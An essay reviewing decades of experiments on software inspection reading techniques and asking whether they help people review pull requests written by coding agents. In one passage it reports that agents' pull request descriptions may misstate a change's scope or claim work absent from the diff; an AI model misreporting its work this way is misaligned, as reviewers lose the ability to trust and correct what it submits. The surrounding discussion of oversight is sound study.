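# Whether inspection reading techniques transfer to reviewing agent-written pull requests

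## Inspection reading techniques and agent-written pull requests

An inspection reading technique is a written procedure that a person follows while searching a software document for defects. Researchers developed and tested these techniques mainly in the 1990s, on requirements documents and on code that came with a specification. Much of the code now waiting for review comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out software tasks by themselves, editing files and running commands. Agents submit this code as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that go to review before anyone merges them into the project. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. The question is whether inspection reading techniques help people review these changes.

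Whether inspection reading techniques transfer matters because pull request reviewers look chiefly at a diff, which displays the added and removed lines. An agent that misread its task or stopped halfway may have left out a check that the program needs, and the reviewer has to notice the omission even though no line in the diff shows it. Part of the appeal of the 1990s techniques is that readers do more than look at the lines on the page. For example, they draw up tests, or write down what each function does and compare that description with the specification.

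Hardly anyone has tested inspection reading techniques on agent-written pull requests. Most of the evidence comes from formal inspections or from code review among human developers. The three settings differ enough that a result from one may not hold in another.

### Software inspection

Software inspection is a formal review in which several people read a document, such as a design, a set of requirements or a piece of code, and record its defects before work continues. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the form that IBM used. The team had four members: a moderator who ran the meeting, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each member first prepared alone, using the design documentation and checklists of clues to common errors. At the meeting, one member, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic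 and taking every branch at least once, while the team looked for errors. The higher-level specifications had to be in the room, and any deviation from them counted as an error. The team was not supposed to look for solutions. The designer or coder made the corrections afterwards, and the moderator checked that every error had been dealt with.

Fagan's inspections were deliberately slow. For operating system code, he planned on about 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. Sessions lasted at most two hours because teams found fewer errors after that.

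Fagan expected the meeting to turn up most of the errors, but by the end of the 1990s a number of researchers disagreed. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, treat the search for defects as work for individuals and the meeting as a way to merge their lists and remove false alarms. If reviewers find defects alone, the results depend heavily on how each of them reads. Researchers compare reading techniques by detection rate, the share of a document's known defects that a reviewer or team finds.

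### Ways of reading

A reading technique, in the strict sense, is a procedure that an individual reviewer follows when reading a document to find defects. Many reviewers have no such procedure and read ad hoc. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) describes ad hoc reading as unstructured, with the reviewer relying only on personal knowledge and experience.

In checklist-based reading, the reviewer works through a list of questions but gets little instruction on how to answer them. Laitenberger and colleagues wrote a one-page checklist for C code with 27 questions, sorted by where to look. Under "data referencing", the inspector had to check whether array indices stayed within their bounds. The same researchers list several complaints about checklists. People compile them from past defects, so inspectors miss new kinds of defect. Inspectors often can't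 tell when to answer a question or what information to use. They leave no record of their analysis, so nobody can repeat it. Because every inspector has to check everything, each may be overwhelmed by detail.

Scenario-based reading is a family of techniques that came out of such complaints. Each reviewer follows a written procedure, called a scenario, that has its own focus. Regnell and colleagues warn that the term can be confusing, because requirements engineers also use "scenario" for a sequence of events in the use of a system. Here it means only the procedure that a reviewer follows.

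A scenario has three parts. The introduction explains whose interests the reader represents and what that person needs from the document. The instructions cover which documents to use, how to go through them, and what to extract or build along the way, such as a diagram, a set of tests, or a written description. The last part is a set of questions, which the reader answers from what they have built. Laitenberger and colleagues give several reasons for having the reader build something before answering questions. Doing so breaks a large document into pieces that a person can understand, forces the reader to work with the text instead of scanning it, and keeps attention on the information that matters to one role. They also give scenario writers a rule that checklists don't have, which is to include only questions that the reader can answer with the understanding gained from the instructions.

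In defect-based reading, one of the two main families, each scenario targets one class of defect. The original scenarios applied to requirements written in a formal notation for process control systems. One covered inconsistent data types, one covered safety properties, and one covered ambiguous or missing information. A targeted defect is one that the reader's scenario was written to find, so an inconsistent data type is targeted for the reader with the data-type scenario and untargeted for the others.

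In perspective-based reading, each scenario is based on the needs of one user of the document. Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, used three roles for requirements documents. The reader acting as a tester designs a set of tests, the one acting as a developer drafts a high-level design, and the one acting as a user writes a user's manual. In the sample procedure for the tester, the reader makes up a test for each requirement that would show whether an implementation satisfies it. The reader also considers, among other things, whether the information needed for the test is complete and whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. The researchers assume that readers with narrow, different tasks will together cover more of the document than the same number of people reading in their usual way.

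One more distinction cuts across all these techniques. A defect of omission is something required that is missing. A defect of commission is something present and wrong. Inspectors knew the difference early. Fagan sorted checklist questions under the headings "Missing", "Wrong" and "Extra", and in the printed sample for program logic fourteen of the nineteen questions stand under "Missing". (Both "Wrong" and "Extra" count as commission here.)

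Omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has nothing to look at. A faulty calculation may look wrong on its own, but a reviewer will notice a missing feature only if they know it should exist. That knowledge often comes from a reference document, which the reviewer judges the work against. For code, this is normally a specification. Requirements have no higher-level document to be checked against, and Laitenberger and colleagues note that requirements inspections often involve more people for that reason.

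### Two scenarios for code

Most scenarios from the 1990s applied to requirements. The two closest to pull request review were written for C code at Bosch Telecom by Laitenberger and colleagues, who used them in a 1998 training course for professional developers. Each inspector received a code module and a specification that the researchers treated as free of defects. Inspectors worked in pairs, one reading as a code analyst and the other as a tester. The analyst had to check that the code implemented the right functions, and the tester that it implemented them correctly.

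An invented module that handles alarms in a telephone exchange illustrates the procedures. It has three functions. The first decides whether an alarm is critical, the second formats a message, and the third, the handler, calls the other two and sends the message to the operator if the alarm is critical. According to the specification, an alarm is critical when its severity is above 3, and the operator should get no second message if the same alarm returns within ten seconds. The module has a defect of commission, because it also treats a severity of 3 as critical, and a defect of omission, because it does nothing about repeats.

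The code analyst first lists the functions and draws a call graph, a diagram of which function calls which. The handler is at the top, and the other two functions are leaves, meaning they call nothing further. Starting with the leaves, the analyst highlights the assignments in a function, singly or in sequences, and works out what they mean. The analyst then combines them with the conditions and loops around them, works out the meaning of the larger piece, and repeats this until one written description covers what the whole function does. A hint in the scenario is to keep the description as formal as possible and to avoid implicit knowledge, such as assumptions about the values of global variables.

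Only then does the analyst compare each description with the code comments and the specification. Any difference may be a defect, and confirmed ones go on a report form. In the alarm module, the analyst would write that the first function returns true for a severity of 3 or more, and see that the specification has "above 3". For the handler the description would be something like "sends one message for every critical alarm". The sentence in the specification about repeats then has no counterpart. While doing all this the analyst keeps five questions in mind, which in paraphrase are:

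1. Does each operation in the code agree with its description in the specification?
2. Does the specification contain operations that the code lacks?
3. Does the code use its constants and variables correctly?
4. Are the calculations right?
5. Do the functions use one another's interfaces correctly?

The second question is the one aimed squarely at omissions, and an inspector cannot answer it without a specification.

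The tester's scenario also opens with a call graph and also proceeds from the leaves upward. This time the inspector devises test cases for each function, enough to check every branch and every loop, and writes some of them down. Nobody runs anything. The tester simulates the function mentally with the test case as input, and verifies the behaviour against the specification and the comments. Again in paraphrase, the questions are:

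1. Is the information needed for a test case available, for example the values of constants and the definitions of interfaces?
2. Are the branch conditions correct?
3. Is there a test case for each branch and loop, and can specific cases reach all the branches?
4. Does the code allocate and release memory correctly?

In the alarm module, testing severities of 2 and 5 would cover both branches of the first function and give the right answer each time. A tester who also tries 3 finds the defect. The missing rule about repeated alarms is harder to find. One critical alarm and one harmless alarm cover both branches of the handler, and because the code has no branch for repeats, nothing in it prompts the tester to send the same alarm twice. A tester who carefully rereads the specification may still think of it. But under the instructions, the tester derives test cases from existing branches, so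 the analyst is more likely to find this defect.

### An agent-written pull request

An agent's pull request starts with a prompt, which may be a few sentences typed by a person or an assigned issue (a bug report or request in the project's tracker). The agent then explores the repository, edits files, runs tests and tries again when something fails. The step-by-step record of this run is its trajectory. When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request with the diff and a description it has written. The project's automated tests may also run. A reviewer can comment, and some agents can reply and add a follow-up commit (a further set of changes), as GitHub Copilot does in an example from Li and colleagues. Finally, someone merges or rejects the change.

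The kind of code review used for pull requests predates agents. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes developers reviewing one another's work in small changes, through a tool, at times they choose, and less formally than in an inspection. The author prepares the changed code with a description, and reviewers read it, comment, and accept it, reject it or send it back. There are no strict guidelines, and each project can adapt the process to its needs.

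When a person wrote the change, reviewers settle many of their doubts by asking. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers of an agent's change mostly have the diff and the agent's description, not the trajectory. So they cannot readily see which files the agent inspected or which alternatives it abandoned. A reported test pass is also ambiguous, because the check may belong to the project or be a one-off script that the agent wrote. The description may also misstate the scope of a change or claim work that is absent from the diff, according to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026).

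Reading techniques are useful only when someone intends to read the code, and agent-written pull requests often have no human reviewer. Estes and colleagues report that most pull requests from agents get no review, and that other agents often review the rest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study of repositories by Duma and colleagues, which found that people who do take part often steer the agent rather than review its code independently.

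The pull request itself may change. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) covers 44 documents whose authors take a position on its future. In 32 of them, the authors would keep it in some form, with more tooling, an added artifact, restrictions on who may submit, or a move away from GitHub. Six documents in the collection contain proposals to review the instructions given to the agent, in four cases instead of the generated code. For now, though, reviewers still mostly read diffs, under conditions that differ from those of an inspection in several ways.

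| | Code inspection in the 1990s | Agent-written pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Object read | A whole code module, 375 to 915 lines at Bosch | A diff, with the agent's own description |
| Reference document | A specification | Often just a prompt or an issue |
| Number of readers | Two at Bosch, besides any moderator | Often none; some have only other agents |
| Time allowed | No limit at Bosch; sessions of up to two hours under the rules of Fagan | No general rule; each project decides |
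| Author available to answer | Yes, where the author attends the meeting, as under the rules of Fagan | Only in part; some agents respond to comments, others cannot |

These differences affect both Bosch scenarios. The scenarios start from a call graph of a complete module, but a diff may contain only fragments of functions, so the reviewer would have to open the surrounding code to draw the graph. They also rely on comparing the code with the specification. If an agent had written the alarm module from the prompt "notify the operator of critical alarms", the prompt would not include the rule about repeats. A similar rule might exist elsewhere in the repository, or the operators might expect it without it being written down.

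A reviewer who lacks a reference document could replace it with "reconstructed requirements", a list of what the change should do based on the prompt, the repository and its conventions. The reviewer could then use the list to answer the code analyst's second question, provided they had thought of repeated alarms while writing it.

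## What experiments on reading techniques found

Researchers have run more than a dozen experiments on whether scenarios help reviewers find defects. The earliest results were favourable, but several replications found no advantage. Most participants were students reading requirements documents, unlike the professional developers who read code at Bosch Telecom.

### Defect-based reading in Maryland

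*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared defect-based reading with checklist and ad hoc reading. Forty-eight graduate students in 16 teams of three read two requirements specifications, one for a water level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. In the defect-based teams, each member followed a different scenario. On one specification, these teams found 57% of the known defects on average, compared with 41% for the checklist teams and 43% for the ad hoc teams. On the other, the figures were 45%, 24% and 31%. The checklist teams had the lowest average both times, although they had more guidance than the ad hoc teams.

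The scenario readers did better only on the defects their scenarios targeted, and about as well as everyone else on the rest. Looking for specific defects, such as data type errors, therefore did not make them worse at finding others. The result also makes it less likely that they were just trying harder, since extra effort should have turned up more defects of every kind.

The evidence that the missing-functionality scenario helps readers notice omissions is thin, because the two specifications contained only six such defects and the difference for a typical reader was small. One specification contained five of the defects and the other contained one. Of the five, the median reader using the scenario found two, the median ad hoc reader found one, and the median checklist reader found none.

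The students found some of these defects without a reference document, which is somewhat encouraging. But gaps may be easier to see in the formal notation of these specifications than in prose or code, because a reader can go through the events the system must handle and check whether the document gives a response to each.

### Perspective-based reading at NASA

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve people took part in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. Each reviewed four requirements documents over two days. Two came from NASA's flight dynamics software, and the other two were generic, describing a bank teller machine and a parking garage. The researchers seeded 15 defects in each NASA document and nearly twice as many in each generic one.

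On the first day, the developers used their usual technique, which had developed at NASA and focused on issues to raise with a document's authors. On the second day, each learned one perspective (designer, tester or user) and applied it to the two remaining documents.

The developers never met as teams. The researchers simulated teams afterwards by pooling the defects found by three reviewers, one from each perspective. Because the result depends on which three reviewers are combined, they formed every possible team and averaged the results. For the usual technique, they combined any three reviewers.

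They then had to check whether the gap between the techniques could be due to chance. Half of the reviewers had used the usual technique on one document and a perspective on the other, and the rest had done the reverse. The researchers swapped people between these two groups in every possible way, recalculated the gap each time, and looked at how high the real grouping ranked. If the technique made no difference, the real grouping should be nowhere in particular on the list. For the generic documents in the pilot, it came 61st out of 924, which gives a p-value of 0.066. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the technique has no effect.)

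| Run and documents | Usual technique | Perspective-based reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 pilot, generic | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994 pilot, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995 run, generic | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995 run, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

In the pilot, perspectives made practically no difference on the NASA documents. Participants complained that 27 pages were too many for one session and that they had not practiced on documents of this type. For the second run, the researchers shortened the documents, added practice sessions and had participants work in a classroom instead of at their own desks. Detection rates on the NASA documents rose from about 30% to about 80% with either technique. The two runs had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but the change in conditions seems to have mattered far more than the reading technique.

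The gains for individual reviewers were smaller and mostly not significant. Reviewers did clearly better with a perspective only on the generic documents in 1995, where they found 32.1% of the defects with one and 24.6% without. The researchers hadn't expected this gain, because they thought the benefit would come from combining perspectives.

The design has a weakness, which is that everybody used their usual technique first. If people got better at reviewing over the two days, that improvement counts in favour of perspective-based reading. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people can't easily forget a detailed procedure they have just learned, and they had too few volunteers for a control group. They also point out that the order of the documents changed between the days. On the first day the generic documents came second, when people may have been tired. Any such effect would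 exaggerate the improvement on the generic documents, which is the most impressive result in the table, and hide some of the improvement on the NASA ones.

Some participants didn't stick to the procedure. One wrote, "I reverted to what I normally do." Less experienced participants followed the perspectives more closely than experienced ones and in some cases seemed to apply them better. Years of experience in a role had little relation to how many defects a person found when reading from that role's perspective.

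### Scenarios for code at Bosch Telecom

Laitenberger and colleagues controlled for order by having half of the developers start with each technique. The 60 developers took part in three runs of 20, each split into two groups of ten. One group used a scenario on the first module and the checklist on the second. The other group read the same modules but started with the checklist. Any improvement with practice would therefore benefit both techniques. After the reading, the researchers paired code analysts with testers at random. They counted a defect as found if either partner had reported it before the pair met.

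The six modules came from systems that were already running and had few defects of their own. Each module's author or another very experienced developer injected defects of the kind that usually surface in testing and that compilers and similar tools don't catch. If an inspector reported a real defect that was not on the list, the researchers added it and marked the other inspectors' forms again. The analysis used between 8 and 16 defects per module.

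| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of two | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Effect size for detection rate | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Minutes per reader, checklist | 115.2 | 118.8 | 168 |
| Minutes per reader, scenario | 145.6 | 132.5 | 150.5 |

Average detection rates ranged from 58% to 78%, and teams did better with the scenarios in every run. The mean effect size, which is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, was 1.08 over the three runs. An effect size of 0.8 is usually considered large, and Laitenberger and colleagues had set 0.5 as the smallest effect of practical interest.

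The figure of 1.08 comes from one of two legitimate methods of calculating an effect size when the same people use both techniques, which Madeyski and Kitchenham (2017) describe in *Effect sizes and their variance for AB/BA crossover design studies*. This method divides the difference between the techniques by the spread of scores that remains after comparing each person or team with itself. The other method divides the difference by the ordinary spread of scores, which is usually larger and so gives a smaller number. With that method, the three runs come to 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06, averaging about 0.76.

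Multiplying the ordinary effect sizes by the reported standard deviations gives differences in detection rate of roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. For modules of this kind, that means between one and two more defects found per team. This seems well worth having if the defects are serious, but it is a smaller gain than "a large effect" suggests.

The pooled significance test also contains an error. Laitenberger and colleagues combined the p-values of the three runs with a standard method and reported 0.000016, which is the result with two degrees of freedom. The formula they give requires six degrees of freedom for three runs, which produces about 0.001. The test still favors the scenarios, but with less certainty than reported.

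Readers using scenarios generally took longer, most clearly in the first run, where they each spent about half an hour more. In the third run they were faster on average, although the difference could be chance. Because the scenario teams also found more defects, their reading time per defect was lower in all three runs, by roughly 12, 20 and 4 minutes. Only the 20-minute reduction was significant on its own, even at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen. With the correct degrees of freedom, the combined p-value for the reductions is about 0.035, rather than the reported 0.001.

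The meetings were also faster, by one to three minutes per defect. Laitenberger and colleagues think that people who had drawn call graphs and written test cases understood the code better and could explain their findings to a partner more quickly. The developers also said they understood the code better with a scenario, but they didn't find it easy to use. When asked which technique was easiest, 34 of the 60 (57%) chose the checklist, 13 chose their everyday way of reading and 11 chose the scenarios.

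The scenarios produced written descriptions and test cases, so the researchers could check whether the developers had followed the procedure, which was not possible at NASA. They collected this material and concluded that the developers had done the work.

No group in the experiment read code in its usual way. Before the course, the developers at Bosch had checked code informally at their desks, and the company didn't want to pay for 60 people to do so again as a baseline. A checklist may be a weak comparison. In the Maryland experiment it was no better than ad hoc reading. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) later found the same for code reviewed through an online tool, with no difference in defects found, effort or false alarms. If checklists add nothing, then doing better than a checklist is about the same as doing better than ad hoc reading.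 But this inference combines results from three different settings, and nobody tested it at Bosch.

The detection rates also combine all kinds of defect, so they don't show whether the code analyst's question about missing operations helped readers find defects. Laitenberger and colleagues examined the only three defects in the six modules that no scenario reader found, and saw no pattern in them.

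### Replications and other null results

Regnell and colleagues list nine earlier studies of scenarios for reading requirements documents. Eight of these compared scenarios with a checklist, ad hoc reading or the usual practice.

| Study | Technique | Compared with | Participants | Scenarios better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | Defect-based | Ad hoc and checklist | 48 students | Yes |
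| Bari, 1997 | Defect-based | Ad hoc and checklist | 30 students | No |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | Defect-based | Checklist | 50 students | On one document of two |
| Linköping, 1998 | Defect-based | Checklist | 24 students | No |
| Lucent, 1998 | Defect-based | Ad hoc and checklist | 18 professionals | Yes |
| NASA, 1996 | Perspective-based | Usual technique | 26 professionals | Yes |
| Kaiserslautern, 1997 | Perspective-based | Ad hoc | 51 students | Yes |
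| Maryland, 1998 | Perspective-based | Ad hoc | 66 students | Yes |

Five of the eight studies favour scenarios, two don't, and one is inconclusive, but the results differ between the two families of techniques. All three tests of perspective-based reading were favourable, though none compared it with a checklist. Defect-based reading clearly succeeded in only two of five tests. The replications in Bari, Strathclyde and Linköping all used the water level and cruise control specifications from the original experiment, so different documents can't explain the failures. In Bari, the scenario readers weren't even better at finding the defects their scenarios targeted.

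The students in the failed replications may have had too much to learn at once. Laitenberger and colleagues note that the researchers who ran two of these replications suggested this themselves. Regnell and colleagues summarise a 1999 meta-analysis by Hayes of the five studies of defect-based reading. Hayes found that the effects differed too much between studies for a single average to describe them well. The two favourable studies were similar to each other, and there were two possible explanations for their results. Their participants knew the notation better, and the studies took place in the United States, where cruise control was more common in cars than in Europe. Hayes couldn't test either explanation with the data available, but it is plausible that someone who has never used cruise control would have trouble noticing that something is missing from its requirements.

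All five favourable studies had at least one author who had helped to develop the technique under test. Porter and Votta ran the Lucent replication, and members of the NASA team took part in the Kaiserslautern study and the second Maryland study. Laitenberger, who worked on the Bosch study, had also been on the NASA team. None of the three less favourable studies had an author from the original work on defect-based reading. This pattern could reflect bias, but people who developed a technique may also be better at teaching it. If so, a team that takes the scenarios from a published appendix shouldn't expect the same results.

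More detailed instructions don't necessarily help either. The ninth study, from Trondheim, compared the NASA perspectives with a version that had more detailed directions, using 48 students. Readers with the detailed version took longer, reported fewer possible defects and had no better detection rate. In the 1998 Maryland study, people who used perspectives found more defects in total than ad hoc readers but fewer per hour. Perspectives saved time at Bosch, but there they were compared with a checklist and the document was code.

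Regnell and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Lund University to test whether readers with different roles find different defects, as perspective-based reading assumes. Thirty master's students each read one of the two generic NASA documents, ten as users, ten as designers and ten as testers. Readers in the three roles did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how fast they found them, or which ones they found. In each document, the students found 24 defects in total, 10 of which were found by readers in all three roles.

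If this is right, it is a serious problem for the theory, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The reported statistical power for comparing detection rates was only about 0.17, so if the roles really differed by as much as they did in the sample, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about one time in six.

The comparison of which defects each role found was stronger. The researchers simulated inspections in which each role was better at finding one third of the defects, and concluded that their test could detect fairly small differences. But in many of the simulated cases, the test became reliable only when the chance of finding a defect that suited the role was more than 0.3 higher than the chance of finding any other defect. The students found about a quarter of all defects on average. At that rate, a gap of 0.3 would mean finding 45% of the defects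 that suited their role and 15% of the others. The test could therefore have missed the effect of a role that only doubled a reader's chance of finding certain defects.

The overlap counts are also hard to interpret, as Regnell and colleagues acknowledge. A role is credited with a defect if even one of its readers found it, so having more readers per role increases the overlap. The Lund experiment had five readers per role for each document, while the 1995 NASA experiment had about two. Of the 23 defects that anyone in the NASA experiment found in the teller machine document, 5 were found by all three roles. For one of the NASA documents, it was 8 of 15. Basili and colleagues suspected that people reading familiar documents had gone back to their usual technique, which would make the roles more alike.

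Experiments with other scenarios and documents also produced null results. Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa, Kusumoto and Inoue (2002), at Osaka, compared perspective-based reading with a checklist for design documents in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. Readers found 69% of the defects with perspectives and 70% with the checklist. In Cheng and Jeffery's experiment, students using scenarios based on a system's inputs, outputs and similar elements found fewer defects on average than ad hoc readers. The researchers thought differences in experience had distorted the result.

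Later summaries sometimes overstate the evidence for reading techniques. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) mentions two further replications, by He and Carver and by Maldonado and colleagues, that supported the NASA finding. But it presents the Strathclyde experiment as a success for perspective-based reading. According to Regnell and colleagues, that experiment tested defect-based reading and found an advantage on only one of the two documents.

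### Attempts to pool the results

*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) set out a method for combining these experiments into one estimate. The data file, *Ciolkowski09ESEM.MetaAnalysis.PBRvsCBRorAR*, has 21 entries for experiments or experimental runs that compared perspective-based reading with either checklist-based or ad hoc reading. It lists the effect sizes Ciolkowski calculated separately from those the original researchers had published. Madeyski and Kitchenham later corrected the data and reanalysed it, paying particular attention to how different experimental designs affect the effect sizes.

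The design matters because of the two scales mentioned above. Averaging the 1.08 from Bosch with a figure from an experiment that used separate groups combines different quantities. This sort of problem is common. In *Meta-analysis for families of experiments in software engineering*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton (2019) examined 13 published sets of experiments whose authors had pooled their results, including the journal version of the Bosch study. They tried to recalculate the main outcome of each set from the published averages and spreads, allowing a difference of 0.05 for rounding, and succeeded with five.

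Correct calculations can't do much to make up for the small size of the experiments. Kitchenham and Madeyski (2024) warn in *Recommendations for analysing and meta-analysing small sample size software engineering experiments* that small samples can make estimates of effect size unreliable, especially when scores aren't normally distributed. With nine or ten teams per run at Bosch and a dozen people in the NASA pilot, one unusually good reviewer can noticeably shift the average. So a single pooled estimate of the effect of scenarios probably wouldn't be very informative, particularly as it would mix results for requirements and code, students and professionals, and checklists and ad hoc reading.

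### What the experiments support

A team that inspects complete code modules against a specification has decent reason to try the Bosch scenarios instead of a generic checklist. Training would take time, and some developers would probably dislike the procedure. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the evidence comes from one company and a course that the technique's developers were involved in teaching.

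It is less clear why scenarios work when they do. The Lund experiment casts some doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from the different roles, but doesn't settle the question. Writing a test or a description might make people read more carefully whatever their role, in which case a single reviewer should benefit too. Experiments on requirements documents give this some support, since individuals did better with perspectives in Kaiserslautern, in Maryland in 1998, and on the generic documents at NASA in 1995. The Bosch detection rates for code are for pairs, not individuals.

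The experiments provide little evidence that scenarios help people find missing code. Drawing that conclusion requires combining the six missing-functionality defects in the Maryland specifications with the overall improvement at Bosch, and none of these experiments tested the two together. A proper test would need code with many defects of omission and a separate count of them, because a gain on them might not show in the overall detection rate.

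A new trial would also need more teams than a single run at Bosch had. Laitenberger and colleagues estimated that a future comparison of scenarios with a checklist would need at least 16 teams of two, each using both techniques, for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in detection rate. This estimate assumes the true effect is as large as the one they measured and allows a 10% risk of a false positive in a one-sided test. If the true effect were half as large, the trial would need roughly four times as many teams.

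## Three positions on using the techniques for agents' code

Researchers ran these experiments before coding agents existed, so the case for or against using the techniques on agents' pull requests has to rest on how the techniques work and what reviewing agents' code is like. There are three main positions. The transfer position is that scenarios help people review agents' code for the same reasons they helped inspectors. The rejection position is that scenarios don't help enough to justify the effort, and teams should put that effort into something else. The rewriting position is that teams should discard the old scenarios but keep the procedure for writing new ones.

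People who write about agents' code rarely mention reading techniques. No single author argues the transfer position or the rewriting position in full, so the versions below combine arguments from several sources, some of them decades old. Monperrus (2026) comes closer to arguing the rejection position in full, claiming in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace human reviewers for most changes. That argument is about human review in general, and the objections to reading techniques in particular come from other sources.

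### The techniques carry over

The transfer position comes from a method for reviewing designs. In *Active Design Reviews* (1985), Parnas and Weiss describe how the US Naval Research Laboratory reviewed the design of new flight software for the A-7E, a Navy aircraft. They thought conventional design reviews failed because reviewers could get away with doing very little. Reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead, read what they had time for, then listened to the designers' presentation. Nobody was responsible for any particular part, and a reviewer who had understood little could avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

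Parnas and Weiss had the designers write questionnaires that a reviewer could answer only by studying the document. In one review, the reviewer compared a module's functions with a list of the designers' assumptions about the hardware, and had to name the assumptions that showed each function could be implemented as described. The designers didn't ask whether such assumptions existed, because it would have been too easy to say yes. Other questions could require the reviewer to write a program using the functions in the design.

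Parnas and Weiss also divided the work among reviewers. For the module that handled the aircraft's devices, someone who knew the devices checked whether the assumptions would hold for any likely replacement. A programmer who had worked with such devices checked whether the list of assumptions was sufficient. An avionics programmer checked the assumptions against the functions. This reviewer didn't have to know the particular devices, and they thought not knowing them might even be an advantage. A few others reviewed the whole design in case the questionnaires didn't cover something.

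The Bosch scenarios have the same two ingredients, since each reader has to produce something and has a duty of their own. The argument for transfer is then:

1. Reviewers miss defects largely because they skim, and because everyone is responsible for everything.
2. It is hard to skim while writing a description or devising a test, and readers with different duties cover more between them.
3. Neither effect depends on who wrote the code.
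4. Reviewers of agents' code also skim.
5. Scenarios should therefore help them too.

Many practitioners support the fourth premise. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled blog posts and Reddit threads, used language models to label the claims, and built a theory from the results by hand. The theory describes what practitioners believe, which may not match what happens. Many believe that agents' code looks so clean that reviewers relax. One wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review is "skimming, not reading".

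*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and about half said they had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. The faulty severity condition in the alarm module is one such problem, and a reviewer who has to describe or test the condition is more likely to notice the fault.

*PR Quiz*, a GitHub add-on built on a similar idea, uses a language model to write a quiz about a pull request, which the human reviewer has to pass before the code can go out. This resembles active review, but in the reviews at the Naval Research Laboratory, the people who wrote the questions knew what the design was for and met the reviewers to go over the answers. A quiz based on the pull request mostly tests whether the reviewer understands what the agent did, so a reviewer could get every answer right without noticing that the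 code ignores repeated alarms.

An obvious objection is that the Bosch scenarios were written for complete C modules. Supporters of transfer can reply that adjusting a technique is part of using it. Basili and colleagues set six goals for a reading technique:

- It fits a particular kind of document and the notation of that document.
- People can tailor it to the project.
- It gives the reader a detailed procedure that others can repeat.
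- Each reader has a specific purpose.
- Each technique covers a particular part of the document, and several together cover all of it.
- Researchers test when it works best.

On tailoring, they write, "If the problem domain changes, so should the reading technique." A reviewer who draws the call graph only for the changed functions and their callers would therefore still be using the analyst's scenario. But this defence is limited, because a diff with an agent's description is arguably a new kind of document, and with enough tailoring the transfer position becomes the rewriting position.

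The second premise has the weakest support. Parnas and Weiss report finding many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no figures. The Bosch results are better evidence, although the Lund experiment raised doubts about whether different roles find different defects.

Active reviews also depended on unusually thorough documentation. The designers wrote down their assumptions even where the function descriptions already implied them, so that reviewers could find omissions by comparing the two. For example, one function reported whether the system was in a given mode, and the designers listed the assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. If they had left it out, a reviewer should have asked what the function returns during a change. A reviewer has much less to compare when a pull request started from a one-line prompt.

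### The techniques do not carry over

The rejection position starts from that gap:

1. To find omissions, a reviewer needs something to compare the code with, and a short prompt isn't enough.
2. The old scenarios direct readers to the defects that people made, while agents make different ones.
3. A pull request usually gets one hurried reader, so there is nobody to share the duties with and no time for a long procedure.
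4. Running the code, or having another agent review it, finds more defects for the same effort.
5. Teams should therefore not invest in guided reading.

The first three premises are separate reasons to expect a smaller benefit, so the argument can still hold if one of them is wrong. The fourth is the most important, because a technique that works is still a poor choice if something that takes less effort works better.

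Practitioners often describe the missing reference document as a loss of intent. One person quoted by Agarwal and colleagues said, "you're reconstructing intent". Active reviews face a further difficulty because the designers wrote the questions. When an agent makes a change from a brief prompt, there may be no person who knows the design well enough to write them.

Agents' defects also seem to differ from those in human code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests by the reason for rejection and had to add an "agentic" category to its original scheme. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers report a smaller share of logical defects and a larger share of functional ones in agents' code than in human code.

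The complaint that inspection takes too long is older than coding agents. Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review!*, writes that Fagan's inspections were "too tedious" and hardly anyone carried them out, while the casual reviews that replaced them were "too shallow". Beck now programs alone with an agent and has no colleague to read the results. *socialize the plan* (2026) adds that no one "wants their job to become spending all day carefully reviewing code" that a machine produced in minutes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. The scenario readers at Bosch spent well over two hours on a single module.

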